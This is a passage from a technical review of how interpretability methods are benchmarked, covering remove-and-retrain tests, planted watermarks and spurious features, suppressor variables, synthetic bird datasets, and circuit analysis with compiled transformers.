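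Hase and colleagues recommend training on masked texts whenever someone intends to explain a model. This does not help someone who wants to understand a network that is already trained.

### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed adding retraining to the test. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), starts with a saliency map for every training and test image. It replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. If the maps rank the informative pixels highest, the new network should do badly.

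They first compared deletion with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The ranking they tested was the worst possible one, with those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were deleted, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been deleted and only the informative ones were left to remove.

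For the main experiment, they used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They evaluated 18 attribution methods and trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and fraction. They also included two rankings that ignore the network, a random one and an edge detector. These are the accuracies after they removed 90% of the pixels and retrained, where lower is better for the method:

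| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

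The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues write that this was true at every fraction of pixels deleted, although their full results put Guided Backprop slightly ahead of random at 10%. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help much. But two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than every other method. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two did so much better.

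Part of the answer may be that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If the deleted pixels are scattered, a new network can use the ones left between them. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to delete whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with the best methods. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), such processing often improves ROAR scores although it uses no information about the network, and maps that contain less information about the network can score better. A method may therefore do well on ROAR only because its maps are blurry.

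*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) identifies negative scores as another cause. Some pixels on a kite may count against the label "kite" because they are stronger evidence for a different class. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these pixels stay in the image, and the new network can learn to recognise kites from them. This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the scores of the three losing methods, which removes the signs, was enough to put them slightly ahead of random.

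### A correct attribution that looks worthless

Retraining also means that ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, which may use different features from the one the saliency map explained.

Suppose x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and x₃ is an unrelated coin toss. The label is the sign of x₁. A trained network uses x₁ and ignores the other two, so the correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁. If deleting a feature means setting it to 0, and a network with nothing to go on guesses, the accuracies are:

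| Features deleted | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 50% | 100% |
| x₂ | 100% | 100% |
| x₃ | 100% | 100% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 50% | 50% |

The plain deletion test gets this case right. Under ROAR, the new network learns to use x₂ once x₁ is deleted, so the correct attribution scores no better than one that gives all the credit to the coin toss. An attribution that splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂ is wrong about the original network, but it gets the best possible score because ROAR then deletes both first. ROAR therefore favours attributions that are true to the data over those that are true to the model.

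Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained, and that removing an informative feature may not lower accuracy if other features carry the same information. They expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of that information is removed, so they test removing several different fractions of the pixels. But the correct attribution gives x₂ and x₃ both a score of 0, so the choice of which to remove next is random.

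Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-ranked pixels and deleting the rest. Instead of retraining the whole network, they briefly update its final layer, which takes about a hundredth of the time and leaves most of the original network unchanged. On three small image datasets, integrated gradients scored best. Cai and colleagues had expected this from the theory behind the method, so they took it as support for their test. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well with a ResNet-50 but barely beat a random ranking with a Swin transformer, which has a different design.

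Cai and colleagues blamed this failure on integrated gradients. One mechanism they propose is easy to check with f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)² at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). Because x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the path, both gradients are 0 and both features score 0, even though changing either one alone would change the output. The diagnosis may well be right, but they had rejected ROAR partly because it contradicted the theory behind integrated gradients, and they kept their own test when it did the same. Their reasoning is circular unless there is some independent way to tell whether the test or integrated gradients is at fault.

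### Class information in the shape of the hole

Even a perfect map can fail ROAR if the deleted region reveals the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the map is good, the researcher greys out the object. A network retrained on these images can then learn that a grey hole on the left means "left", so its accuracy does not fall.

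To see how much this matters on real images, they trained a classifier on the masks alone, black-and-white pictures of which pixels had been selected for deletion. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy without any pixel values, compared with 85% for a classifier with the full images. The following identity shows how the shape enters the result:

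I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I stands for mutual information, roughly how much one thing reveals about another. C is the class, M the mask and x′ the damaged image. I(x′; C) limits the accuracy that ROAR can measure. ROAR is supposed to measure I(C; x′ | M), the class information in the remaining pixels. I(C; M) is the class information in the mask's shape, and I(C; M | x′) offsets it if the shape is hard to make out in the damaged image. When every deleted pixel has the same colour, the shape is obvious, so the offset is close to zero and I(x′; C) includes almost all of I(C; M).

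Their fix, ROAD (remove and debias), disguises each deleted pixel by replacing it with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The four adjacent pixels each have a weight of one sixth, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of one twelfth. If several neighbouring pixels are missing, the program solves for all their values together. A second network was much worse at detecting these filled-in pixels than pixels replaced with a fixed colour.

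The filling strongly affected the rankings of eight attribution methods. With a fixed colour, deleting the most relevant pixels first and deleting the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings (correlation −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of deletion, so Rong and colleagues stopped retraining. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and the test again used the network that the map explained.

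Agreement between ROAD's two orders of deletion is a sign of reliability, but both could be wrong in the same way. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD, too, tends to favour blurred maps. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD works only for images because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. Another approach is to design images whose parts can be removed without leaving a hole.

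### Scores that reverse the ranking

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether deletion scores ranked four attribution methods and an edge detector consistently from image to image, using one network trained on CIFAR-10. They borrowed methods from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners give the same person similar marks. Their agreement measure is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than by chance. Values under 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48.

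The order of deletion mattered even more. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most relevant pixels first, either gradient times input or SHAP (a Shapley-based method) ranked best, depending on the replacement colour. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector was among the best even though it does not use the network. They attribute this partly to the replacement colour. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little information. Painting over an edge changes its contrast but leaves the outline visible. They caution that their results, which come from a single network, show only that such scores can be unreliable.

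Hedström and colleagues treat such conflicts as a question of which scores are reliable. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that even perfectly reliable scores would disagree, because they measure different things. Take a network whose score for "bird" is

f = 0.1 + 0.5 × (beak or wing) + 0.3 × tail

so that a beak and a wing together count no more than either one alone. The full image scores 0.9. One explanation consists of the beak and another of the tail:

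| Explanation | Score with only this part | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this part | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tail | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The beak scores higher on sufficiency because it does more on its own. The tail scores higher on comprehensiveness because nothing can replace it, whereas the wing can replace the beak. Both results are valid, but a highlighted region doesn't show which kind of importance is meant. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight scores and found that they differ in what the explanation is taken to mean, which altered inputs are relevant, and how the results are combined. Some scores instead treat an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change.

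Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should choose a score according to how they will use the explanation. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. They find that the law and its purposes settle some of the choices but leave others open. A researcher who cites a good deletion score as evidence that a map is faithful must therefore say in what sense it is faithful. It also remains unclear whether the network responds sensibly to damaged inputs.

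### An explainer trained on its own metric

A program can search for the explanations that score highest. Hase and colleagues did this for text, allowing most methods about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. On sufficiency, picking the best of many random sets of words beat LIME, a popular attribution method, in nine of ten comparisons. As Cai and colleagues point out, Wang and Wang showed in 2024 that optimising a deletion score directly can produce a deletion order that maximises the change in the output without reflecting how the model behaves.

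Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, proposed both a metric and a method trained to do well on it. The metric, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), sets a threshold on a heat map with values from 0 to 1 and treats the pixels above it as the explanation. The base score averages two differences. One is the network's accuracy with only these pixels minus its accuracy with only the rest. The other is its average accuracy as the pixels are gradually revealed minus its average accuracy as they are gradually hidden. MSI then penalises large explanations:

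MSI = base score − fraction of the image above the threshold

The method, LAX, attaches a small network to a frozen classifier. This small network draws a heat map, multiplies the image by it and feeds the result back to the classifier. Its training minimises

L = error on the masked image + λ × entropy of the heat map

where the entropy is low if the map concentrates on a few pixels, and λ sets how much that counts. L is a differentiable stand-in for MSI, which means that training can follow its gradient. LAX had the highest MSI on all three image collections in the study. Since its training rewarded small masks that keep the classifier accurate, this mainly shows that the training worked. Singh and colleagues describe the result on bird photographs in much the same way.

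The error term also uses the true label, not the classifier's own prediction. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, training still rewards a map that keeps only the pixels the classifier needs to predict "cat", so the map cannot explain why it predicted "dog".

The results on other metrics are more informative. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 classifier, LAX and GradCAM compare as follows, with pixels inserted or deleted by rank:

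| Measure | GradCAM | LAX |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.668 | 0.735 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.339 | 0.423 |
| Base score (higher is better) | 0.374 | 0.345 |
| Fraction above the threshold (lower is better) | 0.599 | 0.337 |
| MSI (higher is better) | −0.225 | 0.007 |

GradCAM has the better base score, so LAX leads on MSI only because its masks are smaller. But the size of a mask depends on how a method scales its values. Squaring every value in the GradCAM map would lower a pixel at 0.6 to 0.36, below the threshold of 0.4, without changing the order of the pixels or either rank-based result. Singh and colleagues also recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI.

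LAX's win on insertion adds little independent evidence, because insertion, like LAX's training, rewards accuracy on an image with most of its pixels blacked out. LAX loses on deletion, which is less like its training. Singh and colleagues suggest that many of these photographs contain several informative regions, so deleting one leaves the others. That would explain the pattern, but the same pattern could arise if the explainer had learned which patch, shown alone on black, produces the right label, whether or not the classifier relied on that patch in the whole photograph.

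On the bird photographs, LAX came first on only three of eight insertion, deletion and related scores. It came first on all eight for a set of handwritten digits placed at random positions on a noisy background, but that test compared it only with GradCAM and four related methods, not with random maps or an edge detector. Unlike with the photographs, whoever generates the digit images knows exactly where the digit is, but neither MSI nor any of the eight scores uses that information.

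## Planting the deciding feature in the training images

Researchers who make the training images can choose which feature determines the label. For instance, they can add a hospital tag to every X-ray in one class, train a network on the images and check whether its saliency maps highlight the tag. But planting the tag only establishes which feature determines the label in the data. The network may have learned to rely on something else, in which case a map that doesn't highlight the tag could accurately show what the network uses.

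### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photograph collection and pasted them into scenes from another. They used ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images for each pairing. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then measured the accuracy of both with the object or the scene missing:

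| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Yang and Kim can say that the object matters more to the object network than to the scene network, though they don't know how much weight any pixel deserves. Their main score, model contrast, is the average attribution of the object's pixels in the object network minus the average in the scene network.

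Two other scores test for false positives in a single network. Input dependence is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object less weight than the scenery it covers. Input independence uses a picture of a dog, which an algorithm adjusts until adding it to an image barely changes the network's outputs. The score is the share of images in which adding the picture changes the attribution of the area it covers by less than 10%.

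GradCAM did well on all three scores. The plain gradient did well on the two false-positive scores but had low model contrast. Most other methods gave the adjusted dog far too much weight in over 80% of images. TCAV, which tests a network for a concept that the user supplies through example pictures, had the highest model contrast. The other two scores don't apply to TCAV because it doesn't produce a map for each image.

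Yang and Kim also varied how useful the planted object was. They trained ten scene networks, with a dog in every image of one kind of scene, then two kinds, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always had the dog. Removing it cut the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when no other scene had it, but made almost no difference when seven or more kinds of scene had it. TCAV and GradCAM followed this decline in the dog's importance closely, while Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed.

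### Networks that ignore the planted feature

Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scenery can't help the object network, and its 91.1% accuracy has to come from the object. Other tests lack this safeguard. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. The network could classify the backgrounds alone, so the paper treated the background as the only correct thing to highlight. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data for *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. A map that highlights the dog may therefore be correct for that network.

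The same problem affects graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. In a typical test, researchers attach a small pattern of nodes, called a motif, to a random graph, make the label depend on it and treat its links as the correct explanation. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes five pitfalls that arise because the trained network does not use those links. For example, if one class contains a ring and the other a house-shaped motif, the network can look for rings and answer "house" whenever it finds none. If it does, a faithful explanation of that answer need not highlight the house.

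### Labels that force the network to use the feature

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by making all the other evidence useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species, replaced the labels with coin tosses and altered every image whose new label was positive, for example by adding a watermark. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The birds now carry no information about the label, so a network that relies on them alone will be right about half the time on new images.
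2. The trained network is right more than 95% of the time on new images.
3. Luck cannot explain this. With 200 test images, the chance of guessing at least 190 correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³.
4. The network must therefore use the alteration.

If each original label is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. Yona and Greenfeld use similar reasoning in their test with pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon. They write that they know the correct maps only because the network must attend to one object and ignore the other to reach high accuracy.

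Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise and a watermark. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, almost all of the attribution should fall in the area where an alteration could appear, even in images without one, since a missing watermark is also evidence. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but on average it put only 69% of the attribution in this area. Spreading the attribution evenly would have put 40% there, because the area covered that share of the image. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, so a map may mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer.

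Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which some language networks use to decide how much each word contributes to a summary of the text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, yet these words received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. They conclude that attention can hardly be used to attribute a network's decision to particular words. However, this network mixes information between words before it applies attention, so it could tell "a" from "the" by attending to a neighbouring word.

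When other features are also useful, the accuracy argument doesn't determine how much credit the planted feature should get, so Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to set a minimum. Suppose r is 0.8 and the network is perfect. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, the birds alone give at most 80%, and the altered area alone gives 100%. The altered area raises accuracy by 50 points if it is added first and by at least 20 if it is added after the birds, an average of at least 35. Both features together raise accuracy by 50 points, so the altered area should get at least 70% of the credit. For any perfect network, the minimum is 1.5 − r. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its scores for other alterations did not. The minimum depends on accepting Shapley's way of dividing credit.

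The argument also doesn't show which pixels the network uses. The watermark consisted of the letters "IMG" and four digits, and a network could recognise it from a single letter. Researchers would know the exact calculation only if they planted the mechanism too, for instance by building the network's weights from a known program.

The network may also use pixels outside the altered area. For example, a good network might compare the centre of a photograph with its edges to tell whether someone has dimmed the centre, because the whole photograph may be dark. The label can't be predicted from the edges alone, and Zhou and colleagues' score would count attribution to the edges as misplaced.

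### A useful feature that says nothing about the label

The edges of the dimmed photograph are an example of a suppressor variable. A suppressor has no statistical association with the label, but it helps a model to remove noise from a feature that does. Suppose there are two features:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the class. A network can recover the signal exactly by computing

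f = x₁ − x₂

If the signal is 1 and the noise is 0.5, then x₁ is 1.5, x₂ is 0.5 and the output is 1. The attributions for this input are:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from this feature alone | 84% | 50% |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values, true to the data | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Even the version of the Shapley method that is true to the data gives x₂ a little credit, because x₁ = 1.5 leaves some doubt about the class and x₂ removes it.

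Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to suppressors in 2014, in work on linear models of brain scans. Haufe, Rick Wilming and others have since argued that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label, which makes any weight on x₂ an error. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), SHAP, LIME, LRP and several other methods failed to meet this standard on simulated data. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a two-feature problem and found that most of the methods they studied give a suppressor non-zero weight when the noise in the two features is correlated.

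They worry about how people will use the explanations. For example, a doctor who sees weight on x₂ may mistake it for a sign of disease, or lose trust in a sound model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* adds that an explanation of what someone should change to get a different result may include a suppressor. Changing the suppressor would alter the model's output but not the real outcome.

The opposing view is that an explanation that gives weight to x₂ reports the model faithfully. Raising x₂ by 1 changes the output of f as much as raising x₁ by 1, and without x₂ the accuracy would drop from 100% to 84%. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take this view and want an explanation to describe how the model makes its prediction, even when the model relies on correlations that it shouldn't.

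The choice between these views affects benchmark results. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy images and scored 16 attribution methods by how well they highlighted only the blocks. No method was best overall. In some images they smoothed the noise, so that the pixels around a block resembled the noise inside it and could act as suppressors. Most methods then scored lower, and on two of the four tasks an edge detector beat nearly all of them.

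Clark and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the methods' difficulty with suppressors, but the networks may well have used the surrounding pixels. On the simplest task, a linear model was right 89.7% of the time with unsmoothed noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the blocks were fainter in the smoothed noise. A map that highlighted the pixels a network used to subtract the noise would be faithful and still lose points. The edge detector succeeded by finding the blocks without using the network at all, which also shows that the scores don't measure faithfulness.

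For someone who wants to know what a network does, the mistake would be to give x₂ a score of zero, because that would hide half of the calculation. Whether x₂ is associated with the label is a separate question, which a simple statistical test on the data can answer. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that combining such tests with a model can distinguish the informative features the model uses from suppressors.

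### Watermarks that stand out whatever the network learned

In a well-known 2019 example, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that LRP saliency maps for a classifier that told horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other. Clark and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can highlight a watermark even when the network has not learned to associate it with a class.

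Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The networks from the first setting clearly relied on the watermark. Their score for telling the classes apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when tested on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

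In all three settings, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

Some of this attribution could still be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermark did affect them, and those trained on uninformative watermarks may have used the area to subtract the watermark from the picture. Another experiment by Clark and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They stored the same photographs with black as 1 and white as 0, and the networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. With several methods, including integrated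 gradients in two of the three settings, the watermark now lowered the attribution of its area. With the usual baseline of zero, integrated gradients compares the image with black in the original format and with white in the new one. The two maps therefore measure different things, and anyone who read both as showing what mattered to the network would reach opposite conclusions about the same watermark.

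Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found similar false alarms. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of images. To check whether a network relied on the planted signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had the signal in training. They compared networks whose predictions switched more than 85% of the time with normal networks whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time.

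The next table gives the results for dog photographs with the tag. It shows the structural similarity (SSIM) between each method's map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The tag stood out almost equally whether or not the network relied on it, and the plain gradient even came closer to the ideal map when the network did not. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, at about 0.2 for integrated gradients and Guided Backprop. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background.

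### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

A user who already suspects a tag can check it without a saliency map, by adding the tag to some images and seeing whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Saliency maps would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues tested them for this use in a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

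Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

| | Sound network, uninformed | Sound network, informed | Network with a shortcut, uninformed | Network with a shortcut, informed |
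|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the network with the shortcut. Among uninformed participants, each type of explanation lowered that network's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt. But showing influential training images also lowered the sound network's rating from 4 to 3.

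Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network using maps of ordinary images without the planted signal, which is what a user unaware of the signal might see. They concluded that these maps would not alert anyone to the problem. When the signal was a hospital tag, however, the similarity between the two networks' maps was weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, at 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backprop. So the maps did differ, but a user normally has only one network and can't tell from an unfamiliar-looking map that a tag is the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with their pessimism and argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

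### Reference scores taken from the network's behaviour

Researchers can remove something from an image and measure how the network's output changes, so they don't have to assume what it learned. But as the deletion test showed, removing things can produce images unlike the training data. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset designed to avoid this. A program draws cartoon birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. It can redraw any bird without one of these parts, leaving no hole in the picture. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the redrawn images resemble ones the network was trained on.

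The reference score of a part is how much the network's output falls when that part is removed. An attribution method does well if it ranks the parts in the same order as the reference scores do. Hesse and colleagues combine this with other checks, such as whether the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted parts remain.

They acknowledge that their reference scores treat each part as if the network processed it separately, so two parts that can replace each other, like the beak and the wing in the earlier example, would both get a reference score of zero even though the network uses them.

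Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet scored best overall. This network classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so its design suits an attribution map unusually well. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. However, the order of the methods changed between network architectures, and all combinations were weak at ranking the parts by importance.

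Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, time series that trace their outlines, and tables of numbers. The reference scores come from the model's own outputs, so the approach also works for testing explanations of inaccurate models, such as their time-series classifier, which scored only 0.63 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. Zhou and colleagues' argument depends on high accuracy, so it could not be used with such models.

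For the tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The reference score for a feature is the change in output when its value drops by one step. The plain gradient had a similarity of 0.980 to these scores, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients and 0.560 for LIME. But the gradient's high score is an example of circular evaluation, because a change in output over one small step is nearly the definition of a gradient. In the earlier example of an output that rises with x₁ and then levels off, lowering x₁ by one step would change nothing, so its reference score would be 0, and integrated gradients would score lower for giving x₁ credit.

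### Conflicting rankings

No method did best on all of these tests. Guided Backprop came closest to the ideal map when a network relied on a tag, but it was also the most likely to highlight a tag that a normal network ignored. It also barely responded when Yang and Kim changed how useful the dog was. It may have come close to the ideal map because its own maps are clean and the ideal map is dark apart from the tag. A test that includes only networks known to use the planted feature would not show whether a method also highlights that feature when a network ignores it.

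Even within a single benchmark, two measures can rank the methods differently. On the bird silhouettes, integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, had the highest similarity to the reference scores, at 0.380, and LIME had the lowest, at 0.293. On a measure of how well the maps separate relevant from irrelevant areas, LIME came first with 0.932, while integrated gradients scored 0.510, about the same as a random map. LIME divided each image into regions beforehand, which helped it find the bird but not tell which parts mattered. On the time series, RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records the effect on the output, came first on both measures.

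Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test a method before using it to explain a real network, by training other networks that are certain to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it. The results in *FunnyBirds* suggest giving these networks the same architecture as the real one, and the false alarms suggest including some networks that ignore the feature. Researchers run similar tests on language models trained to have a known behaviour. Passing the test is good evidence that a method can find shortcuts like the planted one, but a real network may rely on a faint blur or a slight change in colour that no one thought to plant.

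## Transformers built to run a known program

A planted watermark lets researchers know which part of an image a network must use, but not what the network calculates from it. Researchers use some interpretability methods to make claims about the calculation itself. To check those claims, they need a system whose inner workings they already understand.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on such a system, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had already mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip as it booted three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as the chip's behaviours and the switching of its transistors as the firing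 of neurons.

They first disabled the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few hundred affected some games but not others. It would be easy to call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors", but they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which that game happens to need. The other methods also produced results that looked meaningful:

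| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Each region has its own rhythm | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
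| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Some real influences, but in Pitfall none from the accumulator (which holds results) to the registers (small stores of data) | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

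Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on man-made systems like this chip because researchers can manipulate every part, record unlimited data and compare the results with the right answer. They acknowledged that a brain is not a processor. They thought disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game.

### Circuits and activation patching

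Researchers do similar experiments on language models. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. Attention heads move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Both read from the lists and add their results to them. A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task.

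Researchers often use activation patching to find out whether a component belongs to a circuit. They run the model on one input, the base, but replace the component's activation with its value from another input, the source. If the output changes, the component carries information that matters to the task. They can also replace the activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. To test a whole circuit, they replace the activations of everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task. The choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026).

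Researchers used to test automatic circuit-finding methods against circuits that people had worked out by hand. One well-known circuit, a set of 26 attention heads in the early language model GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a coat to" with the name "Anna". Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, patched the components of GPT-2 and found that some outside this circuit had more effect than some inside it. Patching one MLP changed the output 99.9% of the time, but the reference circuit leaves it out because the original study did not examine it, so a method that correctly found this MLP would score lower. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the task.

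### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, avoided this problem by starting from the circuit. Tracr is a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of attention heads and MLPs. One example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it works as follows:

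| Line of the program | Result | Component |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | First MLP |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones | Second attention layer (where to look) |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Second attention layer (what to average) |

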